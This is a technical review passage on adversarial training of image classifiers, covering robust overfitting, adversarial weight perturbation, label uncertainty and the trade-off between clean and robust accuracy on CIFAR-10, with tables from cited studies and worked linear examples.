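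The difference is noticeable even in the earlier example with $\|\mu\|_2=2$ and $\sigma=1$. An error region of 5% on the far side grows to 10.9% at radius 0.5. If the 5% of errors instead come from a slightly misplaced boundary, the region grows to about 14.1%, because it can expand into both classes.

To get a more realistic limit, Zhang and Evans consider only error regions where people disagree about the labels. They use CIFAR-10H, in which many people labeled the CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% chose "cat", the official label, and 8% chose "dog", the uncertainty is $1-0.90+0.08=0.18$. It is 1 when an alternative is as popular as the official label, and 2 when everyone chose the same other label.

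The images that leading networks misclassify have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. When Zhang and Evans required error regions to have similarly high label uncertainty, their estimates of the highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell well below earlier estimates, including at l2 radius 0.5. However, they chose the required uncertainty to match the errors of existing networks, so their estimate is a limit for classifiers that make the same kinds of mistakes. A classifier with fewer clean errors, or with errors on images with lower label uncertainty, could exceed it.

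## Does adversarial training fail on the training images or on new ones?

The theoretical limits calculated for CIFAR-10 explain little of the record network's 15% robust error, so the next step is to examine the training. A network's robust error on test images is its robust error on training images plus the robust generalisation gap.

If a network fails on its own training images, it may need more capacity or longer training. If it handles those images well but fails on new ones, it has fitted details that don't carry over, and more data might help.

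The clearest published figures are for l-infinity attacks. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that the robust test accuracy of an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at l-infinity radius 8/255, peaked shortly after epoch 100.

| Stage of training (l-infinity) | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust training error | Gap |
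|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around epoch 100 | about 60% | 53% | about 40 points | about 7 points |
| Epoch 200 | 84% | 43% | 16 points | 41 points |

When the network performed best on new images, it still failed on about 40% of its training images. After another hundred epochs, its training error had fallen by more than half, but it did worse on new images. Whether the training error or the gap between training error and error on new images is larger therefore depends on when training stops.

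Under l2 attacks at radius 128/255 (about 0.5), the same network's robust test accuracy peaked at 69.15% and ended at 65.93%. The paper's l2 plot again shows a gap opening between training and test robust accuracy after about epoch 100, but the paper gives no l2 training accuracies, so it doesn't report the size of the gap.

At larger l2 radii, more of the shortfall comes from training error. If a network barely beats guessing on its training images, its robust accuracy can't drop much further on new ones. In the two-class experiment with cats and horses, training stopped converging beyond radius 1.5. Dai and colleagues also found that trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with several classes than with two.

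Synthetic data should also shift the balance towards training error. The record network trains on each synthetic image less than twice on average, so it can memorise little, and its accuracy the first time it sees an image is in effect a test score. Most of its error on synthetic images must therefore appear as training error. The network trains on each of the 50,000 real images about 400 times, which leaves far more room for memorisation. Attacking it on those images would show how much of its 15% error is training error and how much arises only on new images.

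### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that, past a certain point in adversarial training, robust loss on training images keeps falling while robust error on test images rises. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can because test error usually keeps falling even after the network fits every training image.

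Their l2 runs on CIFAR-10 used an 18-layer ResNet and a ten-step attack with a step size of 15/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, out of 200. They tracked robust test error throughout and compared the lowest value with the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Clean test error, same two points |
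|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2%, 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3%, 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5%, 39.9% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1%, 63.2% |

(For ImageNet the paper prints three different radii. The value of 3, from its appendix, is the plausible one, because Rice and colleagues continued training the public ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, whose robust error at radius 3 was about 65%.)

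On CIFAR-10 only robustness got worse, and clean error fell slightly. On ImageNet the network lost most of its robustness and a good part of its clean accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 effect may not be the only cause.

The effect on CIFAR-10 is smaller under l2 attacks than under l-infinity attacks. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that, with the same 18-layer network, robust accuracy fell by 3.2 points under l2 and 8.4 points under l-infinity.

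The l-infinity learning curve on CIFAR-10 is typical. Robust test error falls abruptly when the learning rate is first cut, reaches 43.2% soon afterwards, and then climbs to 51.4% by the end of training. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate gradually under l-infinity attacks. This made the curves smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and their best scores were worse than with the abrupt cut. Overfitting can also start before the learning rate is cut. On SVHN under l2 attacks, where training started at the lower rate of 0.01, robust test error began to rise after the ninth epoch, long before any cut.

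Catastrophic overfitting, which can occur in single-step training, is a different failure that shows up under a stronger attack on the training images. In robust overfitting, the model remains robust to the same attack on the training images but loses robustness on new ones.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network from before the decline. Early stopping accounted for much of the improvement that later methods claimed. TRADES reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity radius 8/255, an apparent advance over plain adversarial training. But Rice and colleagues got 42.3% by stopping plain adversarial training early, with the same architecture and against the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, so its published advantage had depended on early stopping.

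These stopping points were chosen using test scores, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. An 18-layer network reached 46.9% robust error when the stopping point was chosen using 1,000 images held out from the training set, compared with 46.7% when it was chosen using the test set.

That comparison with TRADES is for l-infinity only. Rice and colleagues also ran TRADES under l2 attacks, but found no published settings and used their own attack parameters. The best version had 53.6% robust error, nearly twice that of plain l2 training, and clean error later rose from 15.7% to 33.9%. Their setup evidently didn't suit TRADES, which performs well in later l2 recipes.

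Larger networks also show robust overfitting, but they reach lower robust error. Rice and colleagues varied the width of a WideResNet under l-infinity attacks. At every width, robust error on new images was clearly higher at the end of training than at its lowest point. That lowest point kept falling as the networks grew, so making a network bigger and training it longer have opposite effects on new images. Rice and colleagues note that earlier work had briefly observed the same pattern under l2.

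Early stopping is now routine, and the record l2 recipe includes it. Robust overfitting in the narrow sense, a drop in robust test accuracy late in training, therefore lowers that accuracy by at most about three points on CIFAR-10, in l2 runs that don't stop early. It can't explain the record network's remaining errors, though whatever causes it may also widen the gap between training and test robust accuracy before the drop begins.

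### Adversarial weight perturbation

For a few years, the most promising way to beat early stopping without extra data was to make the training loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, the loss is flat where small changes in the weights barely affect it and sharp where they raise it steeply.

To measure sharpness, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* moves the weights by increasing amounts in a random direction and computes the adversarial loss at each point. The attack must be rerun on each altered network because perturbations computed for the original network are weaker against the altered ones. Earlier researchers had reused the original perturbations and found no clear link between sharpness and the gap.

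With fresh attacks, a sharper surface accompanies a wider gap. In the l2 experiment on CIFAR-10, the surface is flat and the gap is small until the learning rate first drops, and then the surface sharpens and the gap widens. On its own this is weak evidence, since many other things also change late in training.

Changing the sharpness directly is a better test, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does so by attacking the weights as well as the images. Each update goes through these steps:

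1. Attack the batch of images with PGD as usual.
2. Holding those images fixed, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss.
3. In each layer, cap the length of this move at a small fraction $\gamma$ of the length of the layer's weights, typically 0.5% or 1%.
4. At the displaced weights, compute the gradient again and take an ordinary training step to lower the loss.
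5. Subtract the displacement from step 2.

Suppose two settings of the weights have adversarial training losses of 0.10 and 0.12, and the worst small change to the weights raises these losses to 0.60 and 0.13. The first setting is better under plain adversarial training's objective, but the second is better under AWP's, which uses the loss after the change.

The cap is relative because a layer's scale is partly arbitrary. In a network with the usual ReLU activation, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so a fixed cap would have different effects on two networks that compute the same function. One gradient step on the weights is enough, and it adds about 8% to the training time.

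Random displacements are much less effective, for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack on images. In the l-infinity tests, random displacements flattened the surface only when they were at least 60% as long as the weights, and displacements that large made the network hard to train.

Under l2 attacks at radius 128/255, the paper compared AWP with several standard remedies for overfitting. All of these networks have 18 layers, and the test attack takes 20 steps:

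| Training on CIFAR-10, l2 | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Clean accuracy at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 69.15% | 65.93% | 3.2 | 89.57% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 67.78% | 63.62% | 4.2 | 88.57% |
| Cutout (hides part of each image) | 69.38% | 67.68% | 1.7 | 88.36% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 70.11% | 68.20% | 1.9 | 87.29% |
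| AWP | 72.69% | 72.08% | 0.6 | 90.18% |

The other remedies used settings tuned for l-infinity attacks, which may put them at a disadvantage. Even so, AWP prevents the late decline and also raises the best robust accuracy. Its best network beats the best early-stopped one by 3.5 points and has slightly higher clean accuracy, whereas under l-infinity attacks the gain in robustness came with a 3.6-point loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at the same l2 radius, AWP raised the best robust accuracy from 41.33% to 45.60% and the final robust accuracy from 35.27% to 44.66%.

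A flat loss surface isn't enough for high robust accuracy on test images. In the l-infinity comparison of methods, early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy, but not the best test score, because its robust accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. When the weight perturbation was too strong, with $\gamma$ at 2%, the gap shrank further, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

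The paper supports the method with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee for networks with random noise in their weights. With high probability, the expected robust error of such a network on new images is at most

$$\text{training error}+\text{average rise in training error under the noise}+\text{a complexity term}.$$

AWP reduces the worst rise in a small region, which should reduce the average rise too. But for a network with 11 million weights trained on 50,000 images, noise with a norm about 1% of the weights' norm makes the complexity term much larger than 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, and the support for AWP comes from experiments.

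### Does the network memorise bad examples?

One explanation of robust overfitting is memorisation. Some training photographs are very unusual for their class, and a few are mislabelled. The network may be able to fit these only by learning them individually.

Ordinary networks memorise such images too, usually with little harm to test accuracy, so memorisation alone doesn't explain why robustness should suffer more. An ordinary network can fit a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" with a decision boundary that passes very close to the image. An adversarially trained network must output "dog" everywhere within a distance of 0.5 from the image, and a smooth network may have to bend its boundary over a wider area to do so. Images of similar cats may then still be classified correctly but lie closer to the boundary.

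This would raise robust error and leave clean error nearly unchanged, as happened in the l2 run on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity figures also point to memorisation, in the broad sense that what the network learned about additional training images evidently didn't carry over to new ones. Between epochs 100 and 200, it became robust on about 12,000 more training images but on about 1,000 fewer of the 10,000 test images.

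None of this shows that mislabelled or unusual images are the cause. Testing that under l2 would require removing such images, retraining at radius 0.5 and checking whether the late decline shrinks. Rice and colleagues and the AWP paper report their l2 results as averages over whole datasets, which provide no evidence either way.

### Are the labels too certain?

A second explanation is that the training target is too confident. Suppose people shown a blurry photograph would say "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10%, but after an attack they might say "cat" only 70% of the time. Adversarial training still uses a target probability of 1 for "cat". Early in training, the network can't match this target and outputs moderate probabilities. With enough epochs it can, but only by memorizing that particular image, and its predictions on some new images become overconfident.

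If this is right, softer labels should reduce robust overfitting. Mixup softens labels, since an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. In the l2 table, mixup cuts the late fall from 3.2 points to 1.9. But cutout, which doesn't change the labels, cuts it to 1.7, so mixup may help because it makes the images more varied and not because it softens the labels. Label smoothing alone would be a cleaner test, but the small gain it gave during the development of the record recipe was measured under l-infinity attacks.

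TRADES is another partial test of whether soft targets prevent overfitting. Its stability penalty trains the network to make its prediction on the attacked image match its prediction on the clean image, which can be softer than the label. TRADES still overfitted in the l-infinity runs of Rice and colleagues. But the clean-image term of its loss pushes towards full certainty, so this result is evidence only against the idea that soft targets under attack are enough to prevent overfitting.

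### Is the loss too jumpy?

A third explanation comes from the theory of algorithmic stability. If replacing one training image never changes the trained network's loss on any image by much, the generalisation gap must be small.

In ordinary training on a smooth loss, a small difference between the two networks changes their gradients only slightly, so the runs stay close together on shared images. The worst-case loss isn't smooth, because a slight change in the weights may move the worst perturbation to another part of the l2 ball and abruptly change the gradient.

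In linear regression, an l2 attacker can shift the prediction $w\cdot x$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, and shifts it in whichever direction it is already wrong. If the maximum shift is 0.5 and one network's prediction is 0.001 too high, the attacker makes it 0.501 too high. If an almost identical network's prediction is 0.001 too low, the attacker makes it 0.501 too low. The next training step then pushes the two networks in opposite directions, even though they trained on the same image.

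Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, adapt a theorem of Xiao and colleagues that turns this into a bound on the gap. Let $L_\theta$ be the most that the network's output can change per unit of change in its weights. Let $\beta$ and $\beta_\theta$ limit how fast its gradient changes with the pixels and with the weights. After $T$ training steps with a suitably decreasing learning rate, and with a very large number of training images, the bound approaches

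$$\frac{2L_\theta\,(4\beta\varepsilon+2L_\theta)}{2\beta_\theta+L_\theta^2}\;T.$$

The expression in brackets is how much the gradient can jump, and it grows with the radius. The bound also grows with the number of training steps, which would be consistent with early stopping helping. More data doesn't remove the term.

There are good reasons to doubt that this explains much. The term doesn't vanish at $\varepsilon=0$, where there is no attacker, so the theorem gives ordinary training a bound that more data can't shrink. The bound is also only an upper limit, and the real gap may be much smaller. The theorem applies to any norm, but the l2 runs above can't confirm this explanation because they don't measure how far two nearly identical training runs drift apart.

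Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 begins just after the learning rate is cut tenfold, and this timing also fits memorisation better than it fits jumps in the gradient. A lower learning rate lets the network fit details that larger steps would have disturbed, but it should make jumps do less damage, because a jump moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate.

### What linear models show exactly

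Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives the course of training on l2 attacks for high-dimensional linear models, which nobody can do for deep networks. The training uses one example per step. The analysis covers logistic regression on two Gaussian classes, but its most explicit results are for linear regression on Gaussian data.

Write $s$ for the typical size of the clean error (the root of its mean square). Since an l2 attacker adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ to the size of every error, the average adversarial loss is

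$$\tfrac12 s^2+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\, s\,\|w\|_2+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

Its gradient has the same form as that of ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ on the weights. What changes is that the penalty and the learning rate now adjust themselves during training. With $q=\|w\|_2/s$ and $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, adversarial training multiplies the learning rate by $1+c\varepsilon q$ and applies the penalty

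$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2+c\varepsilon/q}{1+c\varepsilon q}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the values are:

| Weight length divided by error, $q$ | Multiplier of the learning rate | Penalty $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 0.06 |

As the fit improves, $q$ rises. The steps effectively become longer and the penalty weaker, even though the trainer has changed no setting.

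If $q$ converges, training ends at a ridge solution. In a direction where the data have variance $v$, the learned weight is the true weight times $v/(v+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.46$, the learned weight is about 90% of the true weight in a direction of variance 4, but only 18% in a direction of variance 0.1. Adversarial training therefore loses most of the true weight in directions where the data vary little.

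Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights. A constant rate can guarantee it in ordinary least squares without noise, because every example has zero error at the best weights and no step moves the weights away. Under attack, each example still has an error of at least $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The gradients cancel on average at the optimum, but each single example pushes the weights off it, so the learning rate has to shrink as the weights approach it.

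This helps explain why adversarial training is so sensitive to the learning rate. It can't explain robust overfitting, because each training step in the analysis uses a new example. Without a fixed training set, there is nothing to memorise and no gap between performance on old and new examples. The same analysis with a finite, reused training set would be much closer to the CIFAR-10 experiments.

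### Why some studies find underfitting and others overfitting

Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fit even their training images poorly. Rice and colleagues found networks that go on fitting their training images until it hurts, and Prach and Lampert also report that robust networks can overfit (a result for the section on training data). These findings seem to conflict, but the experiments differ a great deal:

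| | Dai and colleagues | Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| l2 radius | 1 and above | 128/255, about 0.5 |
| Network | WideResNet-28-10 | 18-layer ResNet |
| Training | TRADES, 100 epochs | Plain adversarial training, 200 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 3 | 10 |

The network that underfitted was the larger one, so network size can't explain the underfitting. The radius is a more likely cause, because doubling it from 0.5 to 1 doubles how far the decision boundary must stay from every image. Prach and Lampert usually use an even smaller radius, 36/255.

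Training length probably matters too. Three CIFAR-10 classes contain at most 15,000 training images, so 100 epochs cover at most 1.5 million images, counting repeats, compared with 10 million in Rice and colleagues' run. In the l-infinity run at the start of this section, robust training accuracy was about 60% halfway through and 84% at the end. Someone who examined the network only at the halfway point would have concluded that it couldn't fit its training images.

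To separate the effect of the l2 radius from that of training length, one could train one network on all ten classes for 200 epochs at radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, and record robust accuracy on both training and test images.

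## Must a robust classifier give up clean accuracy?

A larger attack radius makes adversarial training harder and tends to lower accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy). *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* measured this drop for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network that reached 92.20% clean accuracy with ordinary training. It compared training on attacked images alone with training on batches that were half clean and half attacked. It measured robust accuracy against attacks at the training radius.

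| l2 radius | Clean accuracy, attacked images only | Robust accuracy, attacked images only | Clean accuracy, half and half | Robust accuracy, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 (0.08) | 91.77% | 84.70% | 92.04% | 83.94% |
| 80/255 (0.31) | 88.38% | 68.69% | 88.95% | 67.29% |
| 320/255 (1.25) | 75.75% | 39.76% | 81.74% | 34.45% |

At the largest radius, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Training on clean images as well recovered six of those points but lowered robust accuracy by five. Either this trade-off is unavoidable for any classifier on these data, or a better training procedure would keep accuracy that this one loses.

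### Clean error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an image under attack in two ways. It may already mislabel the unperturbed image, or it may label that image correctly but have a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the robust error into the clean error and what they call the boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{clean}}+R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

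For the record l2 network, this is 15.03% = 4.46% + 10.57%. The equation holds for every classifier and every norm, but it doesn't imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero at once.

A trade-off exists only if lowering one term raises the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which data are spread evenly along a line divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible. The usual norms are identical in one dimension, so the example also applies to l2. However, the classes in this example touch, whereas the conflict calculations for CIFAR-10 showed little or no conflict between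 training images even at radius 1.0.

The TRADES loss comes from an upper bound on this sum. Suppose a two-class network gives each image a score $f(x)$ and uses its sign as the label. The product $f(x)f(x+\delta)$ is negative when the perturbation changes the label, so a loss on this product can stand in for the boundary error. With the hinge loss $\phi(a)=\max(1-a,0)$, the bound is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{clean}}\ \le\ \big[R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big]+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big).$$

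$R_\phi$ is the average hinge loss on clean images, and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier can reach. $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and $1/\lambda$ corresponds to the weight $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no bound of this kind can be tighter for all distributions and classifiers at once. That is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish whether the trade-off is unavoidable on CIFAR-10.

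### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* constructs a dataset on which every classifier faces a trade-off under l-infinity attacks. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature that equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$, and $d$ weak features, each Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all $d$ predicts it with more than 99% accuracy if $\eta=3/\sqrt d$.

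An l-infinity attacker with radius $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature so that they all appear to come from the other class. Suppose the strong feature is $-1$ and the weak features point to $+1$. Without an attacker, the label is almost certainly $+1$, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time and the average of the weak features is hardly ever wrong. But this attacker produces the same kind of input from examples labelled $-1$, and these attacked inputs are 19 times as common as natural ones labelled $+1$. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it will misclassify the attacked inputs if it classifies the natural ones correctly.

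The paper's theorem makes this precise. A classifier with clean error $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta=19\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data can't change these limits, because they come from the data distribution.

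The construction doesn't produce the same trade-off under l2 attacks. Shifting all the weak features by $2\eta$ takes a perturbation of l2 length $2\eta\sqrt d=6$, whereas changing the sign of the strong feature takes just over 1. At l2 radius 0.5, a classifier that averages the weak features still has robust accuracy $\Phi(2.5)\approx99.4\%$. An l2 trade-off requires a feature that is precise but so small that the attacker can erase it with a small perturbation.

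### A small, precise feature under l2 attack

Suppose two equally common classes have two Gaussian features that are independent within each class. The means are $(1,\ 0.3)$ for one class and $(-1,\ -0.3)$ for the other, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1 in both classes. The second feature is small, but its mean in each class lies three standard deviations from the midpoint, so a classifier that uses only this feature is 99.9% accurate. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 84.1% accurate.

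A linear classifier with weights $w$ and its boundary at the midpoint has a robust accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2w_1^2+\sigma_2^2w_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu=(1,\ 0.3)$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the clean accuracy. At radius 0.5, different weights give these results:

| Weights on the two features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.5 |
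|---|---|---|
| (1, 30), best for clean accuracy | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| (1, 10) | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| (1, 3) | 96.6% | 62.0% |
| (1, 0.73), best for robust accuracy | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% |

The classifier with the best clean accuracy gives the second feature 30 times the weight of the first because the second feature is so precise. This makes its score very sensitive to small changes in that feature. The classifier with the best robust accuracy gives the second feature less weight than the first.

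No other classifier, linear or not, could do much better. An attacker can shift the second feature by 0.3 towards the other class, which gives it the same distribution in both classes and makes it useless. This leaves $\sqrt{0.5^2-0.3^2}=0.4$ of the budget for the first feature, whose mean falls from 1 to 0.6. The best accuracy on what remains is $\Phi(0.6)\approx72.6\%$, almost exactly what the best linear classifier achieves.

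The trade-off disappears if the noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The robust formula then becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The attacker subtracts the same amount whatever the weights, so the weights that maximise clean accuracy also maximise robust accuracy.

For Gaussian data with known class means, the best l2-robust linear classifier can match the best clean accuracy only if the classes are equally common. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives the best robust classifiers in this setting and compares them with the best clean ones. Suppose, for example, that the data is one-dimensional, the class means are 1 and $-1$, the standard deviation is 1, and 90% of examples are positive. The best clean classifier moves its boundary from 0 to $-1.10$ because most examples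 are positive. An attack at radius 0.5 in effect halves the distance between the means, so an example's value is weaker evidence of its label and the class sizes matter more. The best robust boundary is therefore at $-2.20$. Moving the boundary there raises robust accuracy from 87.8% to 90.1% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.0% to 91.1%. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so any trade-off there must have another source, such as small, precise features.

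### Non-robust features in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that photographs contain many patterns of this kind, which predict the label well but which a small perturbation can reverse. It treats a feature as a function $f$ of the image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. In Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, the definition of robust usefulness is

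$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right],$$

the feature's correlation with the label after the worst allowed perturbation. In the two-feature example, the correlation without an attack is 0.71 for the first feature and 0.95 for the second. At l2 radius 0.5, the first feature's robust usefulness is 0.35 and the second's is $-0.63$. The second feature is thus the better guide on clean images, but under attack it points the wrong way.

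To test whether real images contain such features, the researchers perturbed training images until an ordinary network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. A picture that still looks like a cat might therefore be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean photographs with their correct labels. The new network classified many of these photographs correctly, which it should not have been able to do if the perturbations reflected only quirks of the first network.

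In one version of the experiment, the new label was random, so the visible object did not help predict it. In the other, the new label depended on the original class. For example, all cats might be relabeled as dogs. A network that relied on the visible object would then learn the wrong rule and fail on the clean test images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks still learned the non-robust features when the robust ones pointed to a different class.

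A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers started from another randomly chosen image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it the same way as the original. Patterns that the robust network ignored should mostly have disappeared. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images, without any attacked images, had non-trivial robustness, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

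Critics found other explanations for part of the first result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations also contain faint robust cues for the new class. In the version with random labels, these cues accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Because this is a lower bound, it is unclear how much of the rest came from non-robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit faults in a particular classifier and use no pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Repairing a blind spot shouldn't reduce clean accuracy, but ignoring a predictive pattern might.

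A classifier may not need a useful non-robust feature, because robust features may carry the same information. If the first feature in the two-feature example had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, a classifier using it alone would reach 99.96% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. The second feature would still be just as useful and just as fragile, but a classifier could ignore it and lose almost no clean accuracy. The experiments show that photographs contain non-robust features, but they don't measure how much clean accuracy a classifier must lose without them.

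### What changes with a limited training set

The theoretical examples so far have assumed that the distribution is known. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers that learn from $n$ examples with $d$ features, drawn from two Gaussian classes. Both $n$ and $d$ are large, and their ratio is fixed.

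Their results depend on whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right with room to spare for the attack. There is a sharp threshold for the ratio $n/d$. Below it, the training set is almost certainly robustly separable, and above it almost certainly not. Adversarial training then affects clean accuracy as follows:

| Norm | Robustly separable training set | Training set not robustly separable |
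|---|---|---|
| l2 | No effect | Improves |
| l-infinity | Falls | First improves, then falls as the training radius grows |

When the data is separable, training can push the loss towards zero by scaling up the weights indefinitely. In the limit, only the examples nearest the boundary affect where it lies, and training chooses the boundary farthest from them. An l2 attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every example's distance to the boundary, so the best boundary stays the same. An l-infinity attacker subtracts an amount that depends on the direction of the weights, so the boundary moves and clean accuracy falls.

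When the l2 training set is not robustly separable, adversarial training probably improves clean accuracy by penalising large weights, which limits how closely the classifier can fit noise. This benefit depends on data being scarce. In the two-feature example, ordinary training with unlimited data already finds the classifier with the highest clean accuracy, so adversarial training cannot improve on it.

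Deep networks show a similar dependence on the amount of data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* found that l2 adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small samples of MNIST, while the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. We therefore can't use the linear theory to predict how much clean accuracy a deep network will lose under l2 training, even if the network fits its training set perfectly.

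Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also describe examples by Raghunathan and colleagues in which the best classifier for the distribution does well on both clean and robust accuracy, yet training on a finite sample still produces a trade-off. A small regression problem illustrates how the examples an attack adds can do harm even when their labels are correct.

Adding a correct training example can increase a model's error. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1$, but neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has varied in the training data. A trainer who picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets both to zero. If new inputs have a variance of 1 in $x_1$ and 10 in $x_2$, the mean squared error is 4. The trainer then adds the correct example $x=(1,1)$ with output 2. The smallest weights that fit it are $(1,1)$, and the error rises to $1+10=11$ because the trainer has attributed half of the example's output to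 $x_2$, which varies far more than $x_1$ in new inputs.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses extra unlabelled images to limit this kind of damage. Its method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary network and uses it to label the extra images. A second network then trains on the original and newly labelled images, with an added penalty for predictions that change under attack. In the regression problem, unlabelled inputs would show that $x_2$ varies a lot. Fitting the new example while changing earlier predictions on those inputs as little as possible gives weights of about $(1.82,\ 0.18)$ and an error of only 0.36.

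### Where the clean accuracy goes

If adversarial training loses clean accuracy because the network has to ignore useful patterns, the loss should also appear on training images, unless the network memorises them. Yang and colleagues measured training and test accuracy for several methods on CIFAR-10, all under l-infinity attacks at radius 0.031. The robust training accuracies below are calculated from the test scores and gaps they report.

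| Training (l-infinity) | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Plain adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 99.76% | 84.96% | 88.26% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 99.78% | 85.55% | 94.30% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
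| TRADES, $\beta=6$, with dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Plain adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by ten points on test images but by almost nothing on training images. The network could be both accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but this did not generalize to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the training scores but raised clean test accuracy slightly and robust test accuracy by almost four points.

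Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. They also object to the construction with one strong and many weak features because its classes overlap, while the classes in real image datasets are well separated.

The table supports their point about generalisation, but only partly supports their stronger claim. These networks show severe robust overfitting, and a network that memorises its training images can be both accurate and robust on them even if the distribution doesn't allow both. The separation measurements have the weakness described earlier, that a finite sample can look separated even when its distribution isn't.

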